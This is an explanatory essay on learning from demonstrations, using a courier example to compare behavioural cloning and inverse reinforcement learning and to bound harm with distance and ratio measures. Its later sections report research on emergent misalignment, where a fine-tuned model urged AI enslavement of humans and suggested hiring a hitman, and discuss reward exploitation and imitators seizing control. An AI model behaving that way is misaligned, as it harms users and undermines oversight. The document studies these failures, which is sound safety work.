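# Learning human goals from demonstrations: robustness to mistakes and bounds on harm

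## Demonstrations, rewards and the meaning of harm

In learning from demonstration, also called imitation learning or apprenticeship learning, a machine learning system learns a task from records of somebody doing it. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) explains that this is useful because people can demonstrate some tasks, such as driving, that they find difficult to program by hand. The person doing the task, called the demonstrator, is usually competent but never perfect. The system may copy the demonstrator's mistakes and add some of its own. If it tries to infer the demonstrator's goal, it may also draw the wrong conclusion from a mistake.

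People can give a system a goal by demonstrating it instead of using the older method of writing a rule for scoring outcomes. The system can then copy the demonstrator, or it can infer the scoring rule the demonstrator seems to follow and pursue that rule. One argument for both copying and inference is that they tolerate ordinary human error, because nobody has to get the rule exactly right in advance. Testing that argument requires some vocabulary and a way to measure harm.

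### A courier's day

Suppose a courier makes 100 decisions a day, such as which street to take, which door to try and whether to leave a parcel in the rain. Each decision starts from a *situation* (technical papers say "state"), which is everything that bears on the choice, and ends in an *action*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The *horizon*, written T, is the number of decisions in one run of the task. Here a run is one day, so T = 100.

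A *reward function* assigns a number to what happens at each decision, and the *return* is the sum of those numbers over the run. Many papers consider endless runs and shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a little below 1, to keep the sum finite. The courier's day ends, so a plain sum is enough here. The *true reward* is the function that scores outcomes as the demonstrator values them, whether or not anyone has written it down. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses a Markov decision process, the standard model in this field, which combines situations, actions and rewards with the probabilities that an action leads to each possible next situation.

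Suppose a decision that goes right scores 0, an ordinary mistake, such as leaving a parcel at the wrong door, scores −1, and a disaster, such as a fatal collision, scores −1,000,000.

| | Chance per decision | Average number per day | Cost of each | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistake | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| Disaster | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | 1,000,000 units | 1 unit |

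A policy's *regret* is how much less true reward it earns, on average, than a comparison policy. The comparison is the best possible policy unless the demonstrator is named. A courier who never made mistakes would have a return of 0. The human courier's return averages −2, so the human's regret is 2 units a day. An exact copy of the human would also have a regret of 2, but its regret relative to the demonstrator would be 0.

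Ordinary mistakes and disasters contribute equally to that average. But over 10,000 working days, roughly a career, the courier makes about 10,000 ordinary mistakes and has about a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster. Recordings of the courier would therefore contain plenty of evidence about the small harms but almost certainly none about the large one.

### Writing the reward down

Driving shows why people look for an alternative to writing reward functions by hand. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) note that a highway driver has to balance keeping a safe following distance, staying away from the curb and pedestrians, maintaining a reasonable speed, slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. They say that although they can drive competently, they do not believe they could confidently specify a reward function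 for driving well. In practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

Arora and Doshi give an example of a reward that omits part of the designer's goal. A car has to merge into heavy traffic, and the designer gives +1 for an action that brings its speed closer to that of the neighbouring car and −1 for an action that does the opposite. This reward captures the need to match the traffic's speed, but the designer has to tune it further to account for a safe gap in front and behind.

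In such a case, the mistake is an omission or a wrong weight in the rule, and the system optimises the rule as written. If the courier's employer rewards deliveries per hour and forgets about red lights, the system receives no penalty for running one, and a more capable optimiser will find more opportunities to do so. The courier's own mistakes have no effect, because the system never observes the courier.

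### Copying the behaviour

*Behavioural cloning* is imitation by supervised learning, the ordinary kind of machine learning in which a system fits known answers to known questions. Its input is a list of N recorded pairs, each a situation sᵢ and the action aᵢ that the demonstrator took there. Its output is a policy π with adjustable parameters θ. Training changes θ so as to minimise

−(1/N) Σ ln π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ),

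which makes the recorded actions as probable as possible under the policy. The resulting system is an *imitator*. No reward appears anywhere in the procedure.

Bagnell traces the field to Dean Pomerleau's work at Carnegie Mellon University on ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van. Pomerleau trained the first version, described in *ALVINN* (1988), on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with the turn that would bring the van to the centre of the road. He hoped to train the network later from a human driver, and by 1991 he had done so. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a person driving at about 4 miles per hour for some five minutes. The network received the current camera image as input and the person's steering direction as the target output. It could then drive the van at up to 20 miles per hour, including on stretches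 of road it had not encountered before.

That system already had to handle the demonstrator's errors. The network trained on a store of 200 road scenes, and each new camera image displaced 15 old ones. Ten of these were the scenes the network already handled best, so that long straight stretches would not fill the store. Pomerleau chose the other five at random because the human driver could briefly steer the wrong way, producing examples the network could not fit. These would accumulate if only well-learned scenes were removed.

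Mistakes can therefore enter cloning through the recorded demonstrations or through the imitator's fit to them. Where data are scarce or the situation is unfamiliar, the imitator may give an action quite a different probability than the demonstrator does, even if the demonstrator never errs.

Developers first train today's language models to predict human text. This amounts to cloning, with the preceding words as the situation and the next word as the action. Developers then train the models by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts its policy to earn more reward, so the finished models do not purely imitate people.

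### Inferring the reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) takes demonstrations, usually together with a model of how actions change the situation, and produces a *learned reward*, an estimate of the true reward. A separate step then finds a policy that scores well on the learned reward. In the lecture slides *Inverse RL and Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown associates cloning with the question "How?" and IRL with "Why?".

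Bagnell dates the problem to work by Kalman in 1964, under the name inverse optimal control. It entered machine learning with Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal and worked out every reward function that would make it so. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) restates their condition for a finite set of situations. Label the demonstrated action in each situation as action 1. The behaviour is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every other action a,

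(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of each situation, P₁ and Pₐ hold the probabilities of moving from one situation to another under the two actions, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each situation for someone who follows the demonstrated policy. The inequality therefore requires the demonstrated action to lead, on average, to a next situation at least as valuable as any alternative would.

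Many rewards make the demonstrated behaviour optimal, including a reward of zero everywhere and double the true reward. More seriously, some of these rewards differ in ways that matter. A courier who always takes the riverside road may value speed, quiet or distance from the school. Each goal explains the choice, but they could favour different routes if the road closed. Ng and Russell chose among such rewards by preferring the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. This is a sensible convention, but it provides no evidence about which reward the person has.

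Abbeel and Ng relaxed the assumption of optimality. They assumed that the demonstrator tries to maximise a reward, "without necessarily succeeding", and that this reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as which lane a car is in or whether it has collided. Their algorithm finds the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights. It repeats these steps, including the new policy in the comparison each time, until the margin is small. They proved that it ends with a policy that performs about as well as the demonstrator on the true reward, even if the weights it found are wrong.

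Abbeel and Ng also tested their method in a driving simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately bad. In one style the driver stayed off the road on the right and came back onto it to hit cars. In another the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, sometimes crashing into them. The measured collision rate was the same in both demonstrations, but the inferred weights differed. For the driver who was trying to hit cars, the weight on collisions was 0.1079, the largest of the six weights printed for that style. For the driver who ignored them, it was 0.0094, compared with 0.8126 for being in the middle lane. Inference thus distinguished collisions that were the driver's aim from collisions that were a by-product, which copying the driver's behaviour cannot do. This is still weak evidence that the method tolerates mistakes,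 because Abbeel and Ng point out that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, and the second driver accepted the crashes in advance rather than causing them through a competent person's error.

Inferring the reward can also take less data than copying actions. On a simulated grid of 128 by 128 squares, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm performed nearly as well as the demonstrator after a few recorded runs. Methods that copied the demonstrator's actions needed far more. The test favored the algorithm, because the demonstrator was optimal and the true reward had exactly the form the algorithm assumed.

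Later methods put imperfect behaviour into the training objective. Ziebart and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked with records of real driving that they describe as noisy and imperfect. In their model a whole run τ, meaning a sequence of situations and actions, has probability exp(R(τ))/Z, where R(τ) is the return of the run and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible runs. Good runs are likely and poor ones less likely, but none is impossible. Brown writes the objective as finding the parameters θ that maximise

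(1/N) Σ R_θ(τᵢ) − ln Z

over N recorded runs. The first term raises the score of what people did, and the second holds down the score of everything they could have done instead.

The formula for the probability of a run is an example of a *behavioural model*, the assumed rule for how a reward produces behaviour, including mistakes. A closely related model is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its value. As AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains, IRL needs such a model because inferring a reward from a policy requires an assumption about how the two relate. That assumption can be wrong, which introduces a new kind of mistake. If the model assumes that couriers never slip, a parcel at the wrong door counts as evidence that the courier wanted it there. The optimiser then pursues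 this error in the learned reward, just as it would pursue an error in a written one.

The opposing argument is that a reward transfers to new situations better than a policy does. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, note that even a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless while the reward still applies. If the riverside road closes, the courier who valued speed will want a different street, and a system that had inferred this preference for speed could find one.

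### Comparing two policies

Arora and Doshi review several ways to measure how far off a system is after learning. Comparing the learned and true rewards number by number is of little use, because doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the best policy. Counting the situations in which two policies disagree is not enough either, since a single wrong action in a crucial situation can ruin the task. They settle on the difference in value between the policies, with both scored by the true reward. Regret is a measure of this kind. It requires knowing the true reward, which is rarely possible outside a test.

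Two other measures don't use a reward, because they compare only probabilities. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For example, if a decision can only be right or wrong, and the human is wrong with probability 0.01 and the imitator with probability 0.02, the total variation distance is 0.01.

The *KL divergence* from a distribution P to a distribution Q is the average, over P, of the log ratio of their probabilities:

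KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

With the human as P and the imitator as Q, KL(P‖Q) is 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.02) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.98), or about 0.0031. Swapping the two gives about 0.0039. The order matters much more when one distribution gives an event zero probability. If the imitator never takes an action that the human occasionally takes, KL(P‖Q) is infinite however rare the action is, while the total variation distance barely changes.

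Behavioural cloning also reduces KL divergence. Given plenty of data, its objective equals the KL divergence from demonstrator to imitator, averaged over the recorded situations, plus a term that training cannot change because it depends only on the demonstrator.

Neither measure accounts for how much harm an event does. Suppose the outcomes are now "disaster" and "no disaster", and the chance of disaster per decision is 1 in 100 million for the human and 1 in a million for the imitator. The total variation distance and the KL divergence from human to imitator are both just under one millionth, far too small to notice in any ordinary test. But the average harm from disasters rises from 1 unit a day to 100.

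## Why copying a competent human limits how bad outcomes can be

The courier causes a disaster about once in a million days. A machine that behaves almost exactly like the courier ought to cause disasters about as seldom, and this is the main safety argument for imitation. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A competent person doing the task rarely causes a disaster.
2. The imitator behaves almost as that person would.
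3. If two policies behave almost alike, any event has almost the same probability under both.
4. Therefore the imitator rarely causes a disaster.

Nobody has to list the possible disasters in advance or decide how bad each one would be. The demonstrator doesn't have to be perfect either. The imitator will make the courier's ordinary mistakes, but only about as often as the courier does.

Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. Christiano says its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". The user can be confident that it won't scheme to take over the world unless the user would do so in its place, which Christiano imagines as operating the machine by remote control.

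Christiano has also compared imitation with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a system learns to earn high ratings from people. He argues that an imitator won't deliberately produce actions that the demonstrator wouldn't, while a system trained on feedback may find creative and harmful ways to earn reward. An imitator can still accidentally do something the demonstrator wouldn't.

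Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply the argument to the extreme case of an AI system that gains total control over humanity and then causes or allows human extinction. They observe that no human has ever gained such control, and that very few humans who did would accept extinction. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a human and "easily distinguishable" from one, whereas an advanced imitator will probably imitate well. Since training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from humans, they think anyone who predicts that it will lead to extinction should have to justify every step of their reasoning. Most of the paper answers six attempts to do so, many of which involve an imitator with a hidden goal.

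Their conclusion covers only imitators. They think reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term pose a much greater extinction risk, because developers train those agents to be as competent as possible, and they ask regulators to treat the two kinds of system differently. Today's language models fall somewhere in between. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers keep these models close to a purely predictive model during reinforcement learning. The argument about imitators applies to the finished system only to the extent that it still behaves like the predictive model.

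### Slips, copying errors and errors in the objective

Three different kinds of mistake can lead to harm here:

- A *slip* is a mistake by the demonstrator. The courier reads 16 as 61 and leaves the parcel at the wrong house.
- A *copying error* is a difference between the imitator and the demonstrator. The recordings include few snowy days, so the imitator brakes later on snow than the courier would.
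- An *error in the objective* is a difference between the reward a system pursues and the true reward. It can come from an omission, like the employer's forgotten red lights, or from a wrong inference.

Optimisation affects errors in the objective very differently from the other two kinds of error. Suppose one of 10,000 possible plans for the day's round cuts across a crowded pedestrian square. The employer's objective counts the time saved and ignores the pedestrians, so this plan gets the highest score. Someone who picked plans at random would choose it about once in 10,000 days, but an optimiser that compares all the scores would choose it every day. The optimiser can't distinguish a plan that scores well because it is good from one that scores well because the objective overrates it.

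Cohen and colleagues mention a simulated humanoid that moved in bizarre ways when researchers rewarded it for walking. They also mention that systems choosing social media links to maximise clicks succeeded, but affected people in ways the designers had not intended.

No process searches for the courier's slips the way an optimiser searches for plans. The courier tries to avoid them, and probably tries harder when more is at stake. Behavioural cloning doesn't search for harmful copying errors either, because it doesn't score outcomes. Its training penalises any mismatch with the recorded action, whether harmless or fatal, and the errors that remain depend largely on where the data were thin. This is a good reason to expect most copying errors to be milder than the plans an optimiser would find. Still, a copying error such as braking late on snow can kill someone, even though no process selected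 it for its effects.

This limit has an exception when the machine can't do what the human does. In the Arbital essay, Christiano describes a person who stacks some blocks in about 3 seconds in 95% of trials and knocks them over in the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over almost exactly as the person does. The robot is most likely to match the person on a given trial if it knocks the blocks over every time. This also minimizes the KL divergence from robot to person, at ln 20, or about 3.0. Any chance of stacking slowly makes the divergence infinite, because the person never does that.

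In this case, training the robot to be as close as possible to the person can raise the failure rate from 5% to 100%. The premise that the imitator behaves almost as the person would is false here, and even the closest available imitation performs badly. Christiano concludes that such machines can't be guaranteed never to do anything the user wouldn't do, and that this guarantee would be undesirable anyway, since the right behaviour is to stack the blocks slowly. If the difficulty is that people are clumsy at controlling a robot, he suggests that the system could imitate a person who has help from another AI system. That improves the demonstration but doesn't ensure that the imitator can match it.

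### From close behaviour to close probabilities

The premise that similar behaviour gives events similar probabilities has an exact form. Let x stand for everything that happens in one day, P(x) for its probability when the human is working, and Q(x) for its probability when the imitator is working. An event E, such as a fatal collision, is a set of possible days. The difference in its probability is

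Q(E) − P(E) = Σ (Q(x) − P(x)), summed over the days x in E.

Some of those days are less likely under the imitator and contribute negative terms. Dropping them can only increase the sum. Adding all the days outside E that are more likely under the imitator can only increase it further. What remains is the sum of Q(x) − P(x) over every day that is more likely under the imitator, which is the same whatever E was. This is the total variation distance between the two policies, here called D. So for every event,

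Q(E) ≤ P(E) + D.

D compares whole days rather than single decisions. Two policies that are close at each decision can still be far apart over a day, because one wrong turn can take the imitator into streets where the courier never drives.

D also measures how easily an observer could tell the imitator from the human. Given one day's record, equally likely to have come from either, the best possible judge identifies its source with probability ½ + D/2. If D is 0.01, that probability is 50.5%, barely better than chance. This supports Cohen and Hutter's argument against the idea that a good imitator would usually seize control, because D would then be large. A small D does much less to rule out an imitator that does something terrible in one run out of a million, since almost all of its records could look entirely human.

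For the courier, a distance of 0.01 over a day allows a disaster with probability

0.000001 + 0.01 ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 in 100. Each disaster costs 1,000,000 units, so the expected cost from disasters could be about 10,000 units a day. The human's is 1 unit.

One imitator that reaches this limit copies the courier exactly on 99% of days and drives into a crowd on the other 1%. A second imitator also copies the courier on 99% of days, but on the other 1% it leaves one extra parcel on a roof, which the courier never does. Both are at a distance of about 0.01 from the courier. Leaving the parcel on the roof is an ordinary mistake, so it adds an average of 0.01 units a day. Driving into the crowd adds an average of about 10,000 units a day, a million times as much.

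Real copying errors will probably look more like the parcel on the roof, but the bound doesn't guarantee this, which becomes critical if someone uses the same distance to restrain an optimiser. Cohen and colleagues analysed an optimiser that maximises its objective while staying within a fixed total variation distance of a trusted policy. They proved that, compared with the trusted policy, the optimiser makes only the actions that are best for its objective more likely. This is true even when the trusted policy perfectly copies a trustworthy human. If the best action for the objective is harmful, the optimiser uses the permitted distance to take that action more often.

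A small enough distance would solve the problem in principle. To keep the courier's disaster probability below 10 in a million a day, D would have to be at most 9 in a million. An imitator at that distance could behave exactly like the human except on one day in about 110,000, or once in 11 courier careers. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to include such a day.

### Why rare disasters need a ratio bound

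A better guarantee for rare events would limit how many times more likely they can become. A *ratio bound* has the form

Q(E) ≤ c × P(E) for every event E,

where c is a fixed number. If c is 10, the imitator can have at most ten times the human's chance of causing a disaster. For the courier that means at most 10 disasters in a million days and an expected cost of at most 10 units a day.

| Event or cost in one day | Human | Distance of 0.01 | At most ten times the human's probability |
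|---|---|---|---|
| At least one ordinary mistake | 63% | at most 64% | no useful limit |
| Disaster | 1 in a million | at most about 1 in 100 | at most 10 in a million |
| Expected cost of disasters | 1 unit | at most about 10,000 units | at most 10 units |

The total variation bound is tighter for common events. The courier makes at least one ordinary mistake on 63% of days, and ten times 63% is more than 100%, so the ratio bound would allow the imitator to make one every day. The total variation distance of 0.01 allows an increase of only one percentage point, to 64% of days.

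The ratio bound has a further advantage when nobody knows how large the worst harm might be. Let C(x) be the cost of day x, with no negative costs. Multiplying both sides of the bound by the cost of each day and adding them up gives

Σ Q(x)C(x) ≤ c × Σ P(x)C(x).

The imitator's average cost is therefore at most c times the human's. The courier's average cost, including ordinary mistakes and disasters, is 2 units a day, so an imitator with c = 10 averages at most 20. This bound holds even if nobody has identified or quantified the disasters. The corresponding result for total variation requires a largest possible cost M and allows the average cost to rise by up to M × D, so a small D gives little protection if M is enormous.

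Standard imitation training doesn't provide a ratio bound. It reduces the KL divergence from human to imitator, which hardly penalises an imitator for giving a little probability to something the human never does. Suppose the courier never drives on the pavement, and the imitator does so on 1 day in 100 but otherwise copies the courier exactly. The divergence is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. But no value of c makes the imitator's probability of driving on the pavement at most c times the courier's, because the courier's probability is zero.

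Cohen and colleagues explain that even a very careful learner has to give some probability to many actions the demonstrator would never take, because in an unfamiliar situation it doesn't know enough to rule them out. One remedy is to let the system decline to act when it is unsure. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) study an imitator that hands the decision back to the demonstrator in such cases, and they prove a limit on the probability of events that are unlikely under the demonstrator.

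### Are competent people always safe?

Even a perfect copy is only as safe as the person it copies. The courier's chance of causing a disaster, 1 in 100 million per decision, applies to an ordinary person doing familiar work at an ordinary pace, and an imitator may work under quite different conditions.

The imitator may face situations that no demonstrator has met. The courier may never have driven through a flood, and skill at delivering parcels in dry streets is little evidence of what would happen in one. The courier's own judgement may fail, and the imitator has no recordings of what the courier would do. If something this unfamiliar happens on 1 day in 1,000, and the imitator then has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster, that adds 1 disaster per 100,000 days. This is ten times the human's entire rate, even if the imitator is perfect on the other 999 days. More data would help, but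 Cohen and colleagues note that developers of self-driving cars still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite having enormous datasets.

A million perfect copies of the courier would cause an average of one disaster a day. A million human couriers would too, so replacing people one for one doesn't change the average. But copies are cheaper to add than people, and they may also make decisions faster. A copy that worked 100 times as fast as the courier would get through a 10,000-day career in 100 days, and would have the whole career's 1 in 100 chance of a disaster in that time.

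Copies are also more likely to fail together. If a map is wrong, a million copies of one courier might all turn onto the same closed bridge, whereas different couriers would respond in different ways. Some actions, such as withdrawing savings from a bank, are harmless when one person takes them but harmful when a million people do so at once. Nothing would look wrong with these actions in recordings of individuals. A bound on how one copy behaves alone doesn't limit these combined effects.

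**Careless or malicious demonstrators.** A system that perfectly copies a reckless courier will be just as reckless. Even a few such people in a large set of recordings can greatly increase the rate of disasters. If 1 courier in 100 is 1,000 times as likely as the others to cause a disaster, an imitator that reproduces the whole group in proportion will cause about 11 times as many disasters as a typical courier. The first premise therefore requires that everyone whose behaviour the system copies be competent, or at least that the group's average rate of disasters be as low as a competent person's.

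Imitating malicious people is the more worrying case. In a discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Geoffrey Miller objected that some groups want human extinction, or the deaths of a large share of humanity, and that an imitator of their members could be dangerous. Vasco Grilo replied that such groups couldn't afford to train the most powerful models, citing a cost of $630 million for Google's Gemini. He expected the leading models to keep imitating mostly people who would never cause extinction. He added that calling for a smaller population is different from being willing to kill anyone.

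Grilo's answer about cost concerns who trains the model and is less reassuring about who uses it. A model that has learned from many people's writing may be able to imitate a malicious person when a user asks it to. An accurate imitation would still be limited by what that person knows how to do. How much this limit protects against harm depends on what abilities and resources the system has that the person lacked.

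In the same discussion, Matthew Barnett agreed that imitation is probably safe but thought that Cohen and Hutter had given a weak reason. He argued that no human has gained total control over humanity because none has been able to, so there is "zero data" on what people would do with that ability. He found it easy to imagine that some would subjugate everyone else. His own reason was that he doubted imitation would produce systems that powerful, though he considered weakness a poor guarantee of safety in the long run.

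Grilo defended the paper by arguing that very few people would want extinction, which would include the deaths of their own families and friends, and that most people given $10 million would have little desire to take risks to turn it into $10 trillion. He also argued that a good imitator would gain power gradually, as people usually do, and that there would be many other imitators to keep it in check. Barnett answered that people gain power gradually because they can't gain it faster. He would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent, if they could really obtain and spend it.

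Barnett is right that the historical record combines what people want with what they can do. It is good evidence about an imitator with ordinary human abilities in an ordinary position, but much weaker evidence about one with more speed, access or resources than any demonstrator has had. Cohen and Hutter's other claim, that very few people would accept extinction, is stronger because it concerns what people want. But an imitator could cause a disaster well short of extinction, such as a tyranny. If even 1 person in 1,000 would abuse an extraordinary position, a perfect imitator of a randomly chosen person would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, and the courier's excellent delivery record would not be evidence against it.

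## What becomes of the demonstrator's mistakes

Behavioural cloning treats a recorded mistake like any other action, so an exact copy of the courier also makes about one ordinary mistake a day.

A system trained on demonstrations doesn't always copy the demonstrators' mistakes exactly. If several people make different mistakes, a system trained to imitate all of them can make fewer than any one of them. But some kinds of mistake also change how the system behaves in situations unrelated to the demonstrations, where it may do things that no demonstrator did.

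### Outvoting a mistake

Suppose three couriers each choose the wrong door 1 time in 100, independently of one another, and settle every choice by majority vote. The vote goes wrong only if at least two of them err at the same door. The probability of that is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 3 in 10,000. At 100 decisions a day, this means one mistake every 34 days or so instead of one a day. But if all three use a map that shows number 16 in the wrong street, they all vote for the wrong door, and voting doesn't help.

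Training an imitator on all three couriers doesn't automatically produce such a vote. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) analyses a system that learns from several experts, assuming unlimited data and experts who face the same situations equally often. The trained imitator chooses each action with the average of the experts' probabilities. Its average reward is therefore the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best expert's. If three couriers err 0.5%, 1% and 3% of the time, their imitator errs 1.5% of the time, more often than two of them.

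The vote can happen later, when the imitator turns its probabilities into actions. Developers of language models usually control this step with a *temperature*, τ, which in its standard form raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while a temperature close to 0 makes the imitator almost always take its most probable action. If the right door has a probability of 99% and the wrong one 1%, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the chance of a mistake to about 1 in 10,000.

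However, low temperatures make common mistakes more frequent. At a confusing junction where 60% of couriers take the wrong lane, the imitator takes it 60% of the time at temperature 1, 69% at temperature 0.5, and nearly always as the temperature approaches 0.

Zhang and colleagues say an imitator achieves *transcendence* when it earns more reward than the best expert it learned from. They proved that this happens at every sufficiently low sampling temperature if and only if always taking the imitator's most probable action would beat the best expert. A single expert who usually acts correctly but sometimes picks an action completely at random meets this condition. So does a group of experts who are each perfect in one area and act at random elsewhere, as long as the test covers at least two of those areas. Whether real people meet the condition depends on the kinds of mistakes they make.

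### Chess players who beat their teachers

To test whether human mistakes cancel in practice, Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks on transcripts of chess games from the website Lichess. The networks learned to predict the text of each game, with no access to the rules or the board. Each network's training games came only from players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500, where a higher rating means a stronger player. The researchers then estimated each network's rating from 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program.

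At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500. They surpassed the players in their training data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The network capped at 1500 didn't surpass its cap at any temperature.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the network capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. We would expect this if weak players mostly make reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders. When different players blunder in different ways, no single blunder is likely to be the most common move.

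Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed because its teachers' mistakes were too similar. A player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random errors. They found that players chose less varied moves in the data with higher caps. But they could measure this only in positions that occur often, mainly near the beginning and end of a game, and they compared just three sets of data, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. They also stress that their networks removed errors, and that the results don't show a network finding solutions beyond a human expert.

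A follow-up with simulated experts showed the role of independent mistakes more clearly. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a large collection of facts about fictional people and places. They gave each of 100 experts a random 20% of the facts and a false belief in place of each remaining fact. They then trained GPT-2, an early language model, on what these experts wrote. When the model always chose its most probable answer, it got more than 80% of the facts right, while at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. The right answer didn't need a majority because, for a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on it and the other 80 were split among many wrong answers.

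Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions. An imitator can still outperform its demonstrators if people mostly do the work they are good at. Suppose one courier errs in 0.2% of decisions on hill roads and 1.8% in the town centre, while another has the opposite error rates. Each would err 1% of the time if they split their days evenly between the two areas. But if 90% of the recordings from each area come from the courier who is better there, the imitator errs 0.36% of the time, even at temperature 1.

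This doesn't contradict the proof about averages, because that proof is for the case where everyone faces the same situations equally often. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues prove that this kind of improvement requires that, on average, the expert who supplies more of the data on a situation is better at handling it. That is a reasonable assumption about routine work, because managers assign the hills to the hill courier, but it is less reasonable about emergencies, which have to be handled by whoever is there.

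### How a mistake can spread

Cloning can also teach a system something much broader than the recorded mistake. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for programming help with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it.

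On new programming requests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as it had been trained to do. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It claimed that AI should enslave humans and suggested hiring a hitman to a user who had had enough of their husband. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. For a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

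The percentages come from eight questions, with GPT-4o itself grading the answers, so they don't measure how often such a model would cause harm in ordinary use. Betley and colleagues give a similar caveat. Still, the change from 0% to 20% means that closely matching the demonstrations on one task guaranteed very little about behavior on other tasks.

Fine-tuning on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. The flaws alone therefore can't account for the broad change. Betley and colleagues propose that the apparent intent behind the examples matters. Slipping a flaw into an unsuspecting person's program suggests a wish to harm them, while giving flawed code to a teacher who asked for it is helpful. The model may then generalise from the kind of character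 who would give such an answer.

A trainee watching a courier could reason in the same way. Suppose a conscientious courier leaves a parcel in the rain in 1% of decisions, while a spiteful one does so in half of them. Each soaked parcel makes the odds of spite 50 times higher, and each proper delivery roughly halves them. Over a long period, spite is the better explanation only if more than about 15% of the decisions are bad, so a courier who makes a bad decision 1% of the time won't look spiteful. If the customers had asked for their parcels to be left outside, both kinds of courier would comply equally often, and the wet parcels wouldn't help the trainee tell them apart. Neural networks don't literally do this calculation, but it shows how the same action can support very different conclusions about the person who takes it.

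### Is apparent intent the right explanation?

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found further support for the idea in *Inoculation Prompting*. They put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every example during fine-tuning, then removed it for testing. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment, although the model still learned to write insecure code. They suggest that the instruction already accounts for the apparent malice in the examples, so training doesn't have to make the model more malicious in general. A similar-looking instruction that mentioned writing code but not the flaws had no such benefit.

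Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. This too produced emergent misalignment, while popular tastes didn't. The result is harder to reconcile with a simple account of intent, because such tastes harm nobody. The researchers think the model may have inferred malice anyway, and the same instruction about being evil did reduce the effect. Strange answers of any kind might also push a model away from its usual character as a helpful assistant.

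Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a character inside the model in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a method that separates a network's internal activity into many simpler patterns. One pattern, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable people. It was active in every model with emergent misalignment that they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced such answers. The researchers propose that a language model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters likely to give such advice.

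*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a more direct test on an open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Blocking a small set of internal patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same patterns to a model that had received no bad examples raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. This is strong evidence that the effect works through a character already present in that model, but it doesn't explain why particular examples bring that character out. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested, with some researchers emphasising characters, some the intent that the data imply, and others the training process. Characters and intent could both be part of the answer, since apparent intent may lead the model to a character.

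On either account, the effect depends on what the system had already learned. A network trained only to steer a van probably has no examples of villains to imitate. Betley and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in weaker language models.

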